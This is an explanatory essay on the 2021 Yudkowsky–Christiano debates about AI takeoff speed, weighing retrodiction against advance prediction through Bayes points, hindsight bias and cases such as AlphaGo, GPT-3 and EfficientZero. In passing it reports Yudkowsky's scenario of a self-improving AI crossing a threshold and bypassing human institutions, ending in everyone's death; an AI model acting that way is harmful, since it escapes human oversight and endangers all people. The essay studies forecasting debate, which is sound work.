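# Retrodiction and advance prediction in the 2021 Yudkowsky–Christiano debates

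## The 2021 conversations and the question of credit

The 2021 Yudkowsky–Christiano debates were a series of online chats about how abrupt the "takeoff" of artificial intelligence would be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worked on keeping powerful AI from harming people, did most of the talking, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined from the second session. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, while Christiano expected a steep but fairly continuous climb.

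Part of the disagreement was about evidence. Yudkowsky thought that the recent history of AI and the history of human evolution already favoured his view. He was arguing from retrodiction, which means showing that a view fits, or would have predicted, what everybody already knows. Christiano and Cotra wanted advance predictions, which are statements of what will happen, or how likely it is, recorded before the outcome. They thought a view earns epistemic credit (extra trust based on evidence) only where its holder said something beforehand that the rival would not have said.

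### The debaters and the logs

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make highly capable AI safe. He had debated a version of this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention leading to the next over decades or centuries. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) treated that debate as the prelude to the new one. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him in December 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit he had founded. Cotra was a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had written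 the "biological anchors" report, which estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing computers with brains.

The conversations began with an essay that was more than three years old, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which argued for a gradual arrival of advanced AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for a response, and on 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky spent nearly five hours commenting on the essay, passage by passage, in a chat channel. Christiano joined at 10:15 that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the comments and the conversation. Cotra joined for the session of 20–21 September, which is logged in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, and the three continued from 22 to 24 September. An index by MIRI (2021) also lists a group discussion of technology forecasting that ran into October, and a last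 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky from 19 October to 27 November.

MIRI (2021) published the first of their logs on 22 November, while that last exchange was still going on. The final one, a talk between Yudkowsky and the researcher Rohin Shah, came out in early 2022. Bensinger (2021) edited and posted the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and MIRI deliberately left them raw. The participants typed fast, needled each other and often misread each other, so any single sentence deserves less weight than one in a considered paper. But every chat remark has a time stamp, which is very useful in a dispute about who said what beforehand. Christiano and Yudkowsky then continued in the comments under the first log, where they agreed on their one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

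### Two views of takeoff

Christiano's gradualist view rests on two premises: a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of an extremely capable AI would still have enormous effects. The world should therefore already be changing rapidly when the most powerful systems arrive. As an economic test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By his figures, output had been growing at 3–4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. The usual name for his position, "slow takeoff", is misleading because he expected AI to have large effects sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence, than his opponents did. In the September talk he described the mechanism as a feedback loop that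 starts slowly. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research; the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. He still gave roughly 30% to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky's discontinuity view is that AI may pass a threshold and become vastly more powerful without a long run of nearly as powerful predecessors. He accepted that there would be some predecessors, but denied that a design with 95% of the ingredients must have 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies away with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing with 1.001, though the two piles are almost identical. An AI that improves its own design might cross a similar threshold within a month, or an hour. He also did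 not expect the economy to give much warning, because regulation and institutional sluggishness would keep weaker AI out of most industries. For example, a vaccine that takes an hour to design instead of a day still waits years for approval. Growth would therefore stay near its usual rate until some system could bypass those institutions, at which point, he thought, everyone would die. On Christiano's test, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

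Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted very different endings but similar years leading up to them. Yudkowsky remarked in the comments that, wherever they had a trend to work from, both would tend to forecast the near term by trend extrapolation, which means extending the past course of a measured quantity. That left few differences to observe before it was too late to matter, so it was tempting to look for differences in the past.

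### "Caught flatfooted"

Near the end of his live comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person taken in by Christiano's 2018 essay is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008 and "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaFold 2 was a DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. Yudkowsky added that several of Hanson's hopes "now stand refuted". The charge has a gap when applied to Christiano, because Hanson did not write the essay. To count the three systems against it, Yudkowsky had to infer what Christiano would have expected of them.

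Christiano opened that evening by saying that, so far as Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015–2020, they now looked "much more wrong than right". About ten minutes later he said that if Yudkowsky kept saying people with Christiano's views would be caught flat-footed, then surely "you need to be making some kind of prediction". Yudkowsky offered Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, which he thought had appeared at a surprisingly high level and should now show various jumps, and asked what Christiano predicted differently. Christiano replied that the model was still not useful, that such models improve continuously as developers scale them up, and that he was happy to bet. They went back and forth for more than an hour, discussing chip prices and the income Codex might earn. At ten to midnight, Christiano said that anyone who means to say later that events proved him right and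 took unreasonable people by surprise has "to be able to say something in advance". A few minutes later he said he could accept that their real disagreement had no observable consequences yet, but that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for what his worldview predicted or hold bad predictions against the other side.

Christiano applied the same rule to himself. Asked how progress in Go would look if measured by players' ratings, he expected the curve to be "completely fine", but conceded that he half knew the answer already and should not get too much credit for it. In the comments under *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he wrote that AlphaGo had been very unsurprising and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that lack of surprise in retrospect was not enough, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had earned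 some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by clearly predicting them in advance. He also softened his original charge, placing Christiano in "a distinct and more clueful class" than the many readers who had nodded along with Hanson. Both men accepted that advance predictions deserve some credit, but they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's general picture had been definite enough before the events to earn any.

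### How hindsight manufactures evidence

Yudkowsky spoke of collecting "Bayes points", after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To compare two views, A and B, write the relative trust in them as odds. When an event occurs, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability that A gave the event divided by the probability that B gave it:

new odds = old odds × P(event | A) / P(event | B)

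How surprising an event was does not separately affect the odds between the two views. A surprising result that was equally improbable under both views leaves the odds unchanged, and an ordinary result can shift them a lot if it was very improbable under one view.

Suppose forecasts based on views A and B each gave some event a 20% chance, and it happens. The likelihood ratio is 20/20, or 1:1, so a reader who trusted the two views equally should continue to do so. But if a defender of A later says, sincerely, "my view made it 60% likely", and nobody revises the figure for B, the ratio becomes 60/20. This false 3:1 advantage raises the reader's trust in A from 50% to 75%. After three such events, the odds are 27:1 and the reader's trust in A is about 96%, even though A's forecasts were no better than B's.

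This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past event more predictable than it was beforehand. A 60% forecast recorded in advance could also have counted against A, while a number that a defender names afterwards cannot. If the event had not happened, A would have given that outcome 40% and B 80%, and the odds on A would have halved.

The denominator of the ratio, the probability that the rival view gave the outcome, is just as easy to get wrong. If A stays at 20% and its defender decides that B "would have" said 5%, A comes out ahead by 4:1. Saying that the other side was caught flatfooted is a claim about B's probability. Christiano's reasons for betting apply to both probabilities. He wrote that a bet can correct "for my hindsight bias or for my inability to simulate" what Yudkowsky's view would imply. He said he constantly noticed things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, and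 more that looked like evidence against him.

Forecasters who give honest probabilities gain credit slowly, as a calculation of Christiano's shows. Suppose he gives 4% to each of eight unrelated events and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, the odds move towards Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about two. If exactly one happens, they move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6 (Christiano put it at roughly 1.5). A single bet on an unlikely event usually shifts very little credit.

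### Prediction and accommodation

The formula has no term for time, so if A really did imply 60% all along, working that out afterwards gives the same ratio as writing it down beforehand. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether the timing still matters. They contrast prediction with accommodation, in which a theorist fits a theory to known facts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell gave prediction special weight because he thought luck could never explain a successful forecast of something surprising, so the theory behind it had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data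 usually have some other reason for it, and that the extra support comes from that reason, so a mere guess gains no support from being made first.

John Worrall holds a middle position, in which a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support that wavelength for someone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they do not support the wave theory, which did not specify the wavelength. The bright spot in the centre of a disc's shadow follows from the core of the theory with nothing adjusted, so it supports the theory regardless of when people learned of it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall defends the view that it does not matter whether the fact or the theory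 came first.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify the danger as overfitting. Data contain noise, and a theorist with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise along with the pattern and then forecast badly. In their example, Penny builds a theory on some of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, but it adds nothing for an observer who can inspect both theories and score them for fit and simplicity.

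Anyone judging Yudkowsky and Christiano is closer to the observer who cannot inspect the theories. Neither view was a model with parameters to count, and both left room for choice after the fact. Yudkowsky could choose which breakthroughs to list, and Christiano could choose which graph to draw. Yudkowsky wrote that in hindsight "somebody will always be able to draw a straight-line graph". On 21 September, in the log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano cited a measure on which Go programs had improved steadily for decades. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched the past for a metric that made it look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Whoever drew the graph therefore did not choose the metric with hindsight about AlphaGo, but hindsight could still have influenced Christiano's choice in 2021 of which old graph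 to cite.

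## Yudkowsky's case that history already favours his view

Besides AlphaGo, Yudkowsky cited human evolution, his old debate with Hanson and the abilities of GPT-3 as evidence. In November 2021 he also cited an AI result that was only a few days old.

### From apes to humans

In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky repeatedly cited chimpanzees, which he reckoned have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time, and our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet people later used those same brains to build nuclear plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar change. He took this to be a fact about which designs are possible,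 regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

Christiano had already answered this in the essay, saying that a trait under selection changes gradually, while other traits can change very fast as a by-product. Chimpanzees are nearly useless, he argued, because they were not selected for usefulness, but AI developers will aim at usefulness throughout, so it should grow much more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had noted that the circumstances differ and then returned to smoothness as the default, without working out what the new circumstances would produce.

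On 21 September, in the log by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra asked how much of this depended on the human advantage being something other than brain size. Yudkowsky said that a good deal of it did, but he pointed out that elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. He also argued that if extra brain were reliably useful, large dinosaurs should have evolved high intelligence first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. Cotra asked for a calculation, and he had none ready. She and Christiano objected that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Christiano added that birds are clever with small brains that use little energy, so evolution clearly does not produce everything that an animal has the energy to support. He thought that size, or the number of neurons, explained most of the gap between chimpanzees and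 humans, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky replied that this was to be expected if intelligence depends on good algorithms, since animals with better algorithms gain more from a bigger brain.

Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. He agreed that his model did not require one in the same way, and he expected 95% of the machinery to have been present in the common ancestor. He still thought that brain circuitry had changed a lot along the way. But if most of the machinery was already there, the later evolution of humans could have been largely growth, which is close to what Christiano believed.

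Christiano also made a concession, in his November log with Yudkowsky. He agreed that humans had come to dominate completely, with their nearest competitors tens of millions of years behind, and that this looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast for AI than his own. Yudkowsky pressed the point with an analogy to cheetahs. Humans could not travel faster than a cheetah until very late in their history, so an investor who wanted speed would have kept improving cheetahs and ignored humans. He argued that AI investors might likewise fund profitable robots and neglect the line of research that leads to general intelligence. Christiano answered that he cared less about when general AI makes the best robot than about when it starts replacing the people who design robots, and he saw no counterpart to that step in evolution.

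Christiano claimed only that his own account of evolution explained the data about as well as the other hypotheses. If he is right, the likelihood ratio is near 1, so the evidence favours neither man's view.

### AlphaGo and the missing forecasts

In the same September session, Yudkowsky said that anybody can tell a story today about how predictable AlphaGo was, but that he did not recall the field announcing a year ahead that AI would soon challenge professional Go players. He thought AlphaGo had broken the trend even though it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI.

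Christiano replied with ratings that he said showed Go programs improving by about one stone (the handicap unit of Go) a year from 1980 to 2015, and cited an older paper on algorithmic progress from MIRI's website. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 was four or five stones better, and one of those stones came from extra computing power. By that measure, AlphaGo was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

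The bigger jump came with DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of the nearest competition, then recalculated using Elo points, the usual rating scale for such games. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and some more because games a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate differences. That left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

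So the correction went against his own side. He explained the size of the jump by saying that individual programmers had led progress in Go until a large laboratory took over. He expected trillions of dollars to be going into AI before it transformed the world, which would leave little room for another such jump. This fits his general view that jumps happen in neglected fields rather than crowded ones, but he gave the explanation after the event.

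Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record as having argued that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend, which would have been "the actually impressive feat". Christiano offered to search his old comments on the forum LessWrong, and said that people had been making the same arguments at the time. Yudkowsky had no forecast to show either. He admitted that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend that would break. He said that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance before its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed.

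Readers of the log checked that figure. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, another such site. Neither number had changed much for weeks. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind, but by these figures the forecasters did reasonably well, and he was wrong to use the match as an example of their failing.

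The correction weakens Yudkowsky's case less than it might seem to, because he had also said that most of his shock came from the earlier win over Fan Hui, which DeepMind announced in January 2016. There is better evidence that this win surprised people. Forecasts on Metaculus seem to have shifted with the news, although the question covered only 2016, and a person can expect a breakthrough soon without expecting it that year. Firmer evidence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs were improving by about one dan, or grade, a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, when in fact they needed two years. Bostrom extrapolated from nearly the same rate as Christiano and got a very different date, so the rate alone was not enough to predict when the champion would lose. A forecaster also had to know how many steps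 lay between a strong amateur and the champion, and by 2021 Christiano already knew how few it had taken.

### The debate with Hanson

The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is especially useful as evidence because both published their views years before the events. In the comments under *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, Yudkowsky claimed that events had supported his views better than Hanson's. By his account, Hanson had expected AI systems to stay specialised, progress in games like Go to be smooth, and someone to have a program 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2.

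Yudkowsky also admitted in the September chat that events in 2015–2020 had gone further in his direction than he had forecast, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". In November he added that arguing with Hanson had left him much too conservative about how soon advanced AI would come and how early it would generalise.

This counts as an error even though Yudkowsky was much closer than Hanson and deserves credit for that. On an illustrative scale with Hanson at 0, Yudkowsky at 10 and the actual events at 14, Yudkowsky still missed by 4, and anyone who had predicted 14 in 2008 would have been more accurate than both.

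Even the extent of Hanson's loss is unclear. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson's readers had pictured a world without anything like GPT-3, while Hanson may have been arguing too abstractly to rule it out. If so, GPT-3 was stronger evidence against what the readers had pictured than against what Hanson had argued.

### Lines that people draw afterwards

Yudkowsky thought that the gradualists benefited more from hindsight than he did. "Trend lines permit anything", he said. He thought that if anyone survived the sort of ending he expected, they might fit a curve to data that included the last three years and announce that everything had gone according to trend.

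His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extrapolated the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky remembered it as predicting human-equivalent AI in about 2010 or 2012, and so considered the prediction a failure. Christiano remembered a date of about 2030. They looked it up during the chat and found some support for both recollections. Moravec had estimated, from the computing power needed to match the retina, that a humanlike computer would require ten trillion operations a second. If the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

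Yudkowsky thought this confirmed his point, because by 1998 the media could describe the book as a forecast of true AI in 40 years, which made the future look less surprising than it had been to people following the trend at the time. He gave Moravec full credit for the curve of computing power, but thought Moravec had left out a second curve, the progress of algorithms, which also determined when AI would arrive.

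Christiano did not think Moravec's book read like a prediction for 2010. Cotra thought Moravec had deliberately chosen the cheap computer to allow roughly for researchers needing machines they could experiment with. But Christiano agreed that the choice made little sense in advance. Yudkowsky had remembered only the date that made Moravec look wrong, which suggests that critics of trend extrapolation may remember forecasts selectively.

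Christiano still thought history showed that trend extrapolation works extraordinarily well compared with other methods, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had seen people use graphs to correctly predict the growth of solar power in advance. Yudkowsky also argued that someone who believed in smooth change five million years ago, or even twenty thousand, would have dismissed the idea of brains overtaking evolution. Christiano called this a useful perspective but could not see how it favoured Yudkowsky's conclusion. That seems right, because not knowing which trend will hold is a reason to be less certain in general, and expecting sudden jumps requires a further argument.

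### GPT-3 and the smooth curve

Even someone who draws a trend line in advance may be tracking the wrong quantity. This issue came up in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, after Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions for Metaculus, posted a graph of language models' perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard body of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but by Barnett's estimate only by one or two years of ordinary progress. He suggested that it had seemed so impressive mainly because OpenAI was good at "marketing", a word he later withdrew.

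The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 had an impact because it showed that bigger models kept improving, after almost everybody had dismissed that approach, and because of the abilities that appeared as they improved. GPT-3 could, for instance, pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern said that Penn Treebank had nothing to do with the impact. Barnett had written that "we" would have expected similar results within about two years. Gwern asked who "we" were, and whether anyone in 2018 had said which abilities would appear at which size of model.

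Barnett answered that he was only claiming the measured performance was predictable, and that people rarely make forecasts as specific as the ones Gwern wanted. He also found it a little suspicious that the abilities said to jump were always hard to measure. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, made the good point that arithmetic is easy to measure and that GPT-3 had improved at it greatly in a single step. An ability can improve smoothly with model size and still seem to appear suddenly, because developers increase size in large steps.

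Some early data on this came from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks that Google and OpenAI were running. According to a commenter called RomanS, the preliminary average score rose slowly with model size up to about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then much faster. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that contributors may have favoured tasks that small models could not do, which would produce that pattern. He saw no such acceleration in OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, except in arithmetic.

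Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. In his account, abilities jump, someone points to a smooth underlying curve, and the audience is then supposed to expect the abilities to progress smoothly too. He wrote that we want to know when humans will land on the moon, and that we can't predict this from a steady trend in brain size. He allowed that we might be able to if we had already watched the same process on a few other planets.

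Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was offering to forecast things people do care about, such as the jobs AI does, what customers pay for it and its results on any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, he could propose others. Christiano told Gwern that forecasters usually extrapolate performance on useful tasks, not just perplexity. He agreed that GPT-3 had taught people that the scaling trends would continue where pessimists had expected them to break. That lesson supports trend extrapolation. Still, Gwern had shown that being on trend for perplexity is a weak defence, since nobody in the exchange could point to an earlier forecast of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

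### EfficientZero

The log by Christiano and Yudkowsky contains the only example they worked through while the facts were still coming in. On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky posted a new paper about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained its earlier program MuZero on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" at the frontier of AI research. He added that he did not know how many frames MuZero would have needed to reach the same level.

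Christiano replied that evening that it did not falsify his view. Before judging, he wanted to know how fast scores on this benchmark had been improving and whether DeepMind had ever tried to make MuZero learn from so few frames, which he thought it had not. Later that night Yudkowsky passed on Gwern's estimate that the more efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames. Comparing the raw numbers had given a factor of up to 2,000.

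Christiano roughly guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and now fourfold again, though he suspected that the latest gain was somewhat larger. A small academic group held the previous record, and EfficientZero had combined that group's method of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching ahead. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt and failed, he would have given a similar-sized project only a 10–20% chance of a big advance, and would have counted its success as evidence against his own view. But he did not think Yudkowsky could gain much support by citing isolated events of that kind, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher probability and had not lost as much by predicting the dull results in between less well.

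Yudkowsky replied that if a big jump was possible here because nobody had been working hard on the problem, the line of research that leads to world-changing AI might be similarly neglected. Christiano accepted that his view depended on that research not being neglected. He expected it to attract more work than language models had in 2021, and said he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to getting robots to work.

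On 4 November, Christiano found that DeepMind had just published similar work. Beth Barnes, another participant, had asked a friend there, who said the company had tried the key technique before it began focusing on learning from little data, found no benefit and dropped it for a while. The next day Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the word "falsifying" once the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, because he had first thought the gain was tenfold or a hundredfold. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all.

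On 26 November Christiano asked for the credit, because the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about this measure. Any of these could have turned out otherwise. Yudkowsky replied, "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point", and blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news. He accepted that he might be making similar mistakes when Christiano was not around to catch them. But he argued that one such point proves little, because most weeks are uneventful even in a world of sudden jumps. In that world, Christiano would steadily gain small amounts of credit and Yudkowsky would win back larger amounts every year or two. Christiano agreed that the update was small and that the size of EfficientZero's gain remained uncertain.

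### Which evidence anyone had on record

The argument from evolution is retrodiction on both sides. It can support the claim that a modest design change sometimes has enormous effects, since this has happened at least once, but we can't use it to estimate how often this will happen when engineers are trying to build something useful. The GPT-3 exchange was also retrodiction. It gives a reason to doubt that smooth averages will warn of new abilities, but neither view gains credit from it. Moravec did publish dated forecasts, but the argument over them mainly shows how much freedom later readers have in scoring an old forecast.

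Bostrom's estimate for Go and the 2008 debate carry more weight because they were published before the outcomes were known. Bostrom's estimate counts against a simple extrapolation of Go grades, and the debate favours Yudkowsky over Hanson, but neither contains a forecast by Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave their views on EfficientZero before they knew how large the gain was or what DeepMind had tried, and the limited credit went to Christiano.

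## Christiano and Cotra's case for predictions made in advance

On 21 September 2021, after the argument over Moravec, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was "pretty unpersuaded" by this kind of appeal to the past, and again asked for predictions instead. He and Cotra then spent several days offering things to bet on.

### Why a claim of surprise calls for a forecast

People are surprised by events they thought unlikely, so if events keep surprising Christiano more than they surprise Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's way of thinking must produce better probabilities and should presumably keep doing so. They should then disagree about some events in the next few years, and they can write down their probabilities now and compare them later. Christiano said that if their methods agree about everything before the end of the world, "surely there is no track record distinction between them".

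Christiano would have accepted that outcome. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky said Christiano's method had failed but would not say where it would fail next.

Christiano also wanted the bets as a check on his own hindsight, because of which he had already given up most of the credit for his view of Go ratings. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own where they differed.

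Cotra told Yudkowsky that he knew enough to make strong predictions about timing, and cited his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Econlib (2017) published the terms, under which Caplan would pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Cotra thought that someone whose timelines differed so much from those of ordinary forecasters must also disagree with them about something that would happen before 2030, such as how soon AI would surpass a given standard at coding.

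The bet is weaker evidence than Cotra suggested. If we ignore interest, it breaks even for Yudkowsky at a 50% chance of doom. But anyone who could invest the $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation would double it in 13 years, and would lose nothing even if doom were impossible. Cotra also said Yudkowsky put the probability of doom by 2030 at more than two-thirds, which Bensinger later corrected in the log as a misunderstanding. Her general point still holds, because Yudkowsky did expect powerful AI sooner than she and Christiano did. She added that he presented his view as the more uncertain one when it was narrower.

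### The offers

Christiano said he had offered ten quantities to bet on and would accept any other that Yudkowsky named. His list included:

- the income from language and coding models in two, five and ten years
- their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems
- progress in robotics
- wages in various industries, and the size of those industries
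- the price of computing power
- the size of the largest language models

Cotra asked whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end, and whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year. In November, Christiano added translation, self-driving cars, solar power and total investment in AI.

The discussion of Codex a week earlier shows how such an offer could fail to produce a bet. Christiano expected Codex to reach some income below $10 million a year fairly quickly and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said he might take the side of "literally anything else but that", which would have let him win if Codex had flopped. Christiano didn't want that bet, because only a big jump in value, not a flop, would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. They considered betting on whether the income would rise smoothly or in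 jumps, but neither could say how to score it. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, and Yudkowsky added that competition could keep earnings far below the value produced.

Bets on economic growth had another problem. Christiano suggested a bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before doom, which he thought very likely. If he was wrong, Yudkowsky would win only when the world ended.

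Yudkowsky was unsure which trend would break, so Cotra proposed a basket of trends. She asked whether he would bet on faster-than-expected progress if they used six benchmarks instead of MATH alone. In the more exact version she proposed later that week, they would choose several performance measures, and Yudkowsky would bet that within two or three years more than an agreed number of them would exceed the level predicted from models' size. He would not have to say which ones, and she thought they could find somebody to do the legwork.

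### Yudkowsky's reasons for not forecasting

Yudkowsky expected few disagreements about the near term, since both men extrapolated trends there. If Christiano predicted that computer chips would stay on trend for three years, Yudkowsky would predict the same, since he knew nothing special about chips.

Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. Christiano was delighted and asked him to name a subject. Yudkowsky then said he expected someone to collect the data and find that these times were shrinking, and Christiano to adopt the trend as his own forecast. Yudkowsky would protest that the trend was his, and they would have nothing to bet on. He was also wary of benchmarks because researchers work to raise the scores, which helps keep the scores on trend even when they no longer track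 real intelligence.

The basket was meant to deal with another of Yudkowsky's difficulties, which was that he expected some trend to break but could not say which. He compared it to buying options, contracts that pay out if a price moves sharply, and wanted Christiano to sell him cheap ones on a whole portfolio of trends. But he suspected that once they discussed details, Christiano would agree that something might well break and would price the options accordingly. He said that he might not take such a bet himself, though other people might look at the price and be surprised at "how unpredictable Paul thinks the world is". One reader of the log pointed out that if Christiano's price was fair, he already had a good idea of how often trends break, so it was odd to criticize his way of thinking for missing the breaks.

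Yudkowsky's more basic reason was that he claimed to know little about the years before the end. He thought claiming to know anything about the future was daring enough. When he said it would not surprise him if the final rise of AI began in 2022, he was expressing ignorance and contradicting people who were sure it would not begin that soon. A person can consistently be confident about where a process ends and unsure how it gets there. He had also decided not to put effort into learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove himself, and Christiano said that seemed fair.

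He also doubted that ordinary trends had much bearing on advanced AI. The research group AI Impacts had looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, and Bensinger asked why the growth of ships and bridges should be evidence about whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists. Cotra answered that the survey was about how often someone finds a clever idea that brings a large gain when many people are already trying hard. Carl Shulman, another participant, said that past progress, including in computer science, had come in pieces small enough to average out, so a huge leap in performance without weaker predecessors would be a rare event on top of AI speeding up its own development.

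A win on the basket would be evidence about takeoff if the two views on takeoff lead their holders to different probabilities for ordinary trends. If Yudkowsky's view doesn't affect his probabilities for those trends, losing the bet would hardly count against it, but he also can't use past jumps in ordinary technology as evidence for it.

### Who has to go first

Yudkowsky thought that whoever considered the future more orderly should be the one to describe it. In the comments that November, he suggested that Christiano write up his view of the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed, they could bet, and if nobody did, Christiano would still "collect Bayes points".

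Christiano replied that he could give his own forecasts, but that if two surprises then turned up in twenty questions, he would not know whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky. He found most of his expectations boring, and he thought their disagreements would be modest and would show up only when both gave numbers. He said he was "mostly not looking for virtue points". He wanted some sign if Yudkowsky was right, and some feedback for Yudkowsky if he was wrong.

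A forecaster can earn credit without an opposing forecast if there is a public standard for comparison. In September, Christiano had predicted that shares in the chip maker Nvidia would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast but said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano agreed to be judged that way, provided Yudkowsky did not later say that events had proved his own view right. Such a result would show how Christiano compares with investors, but not with Yudkowsky.

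Bensinger later gave a better reason for Christiano to forecast alone. A commenter called Jotto had argued that only properly scored forecasts count as a track record. Bensinger thought a hundred recorded forecasts of AI benchmarks would be useful, but would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence on how well people reason about advanced AI. He made an exception for someone who predicted machine learning extremely well for years, because he and Yudkowsky did not believe the field was that predictable. Their belief is itself a forecast that Christiano could test alone, since a long run of accurate, detailed predictions would count against it.

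Yudkowsky also denied that he was obliged to make a forecast. Judging by what gradualists had written before AlphaGo, he thought it had surprised them, but he did not see why he should therefore know what to bet on next. He was right about individual events, since a critic can know that someone is overconfident without knowing what their next mistake will be. But if the criticism is that such mistakes keep happening, it is a claim about their frequency, which the basket would have tested.

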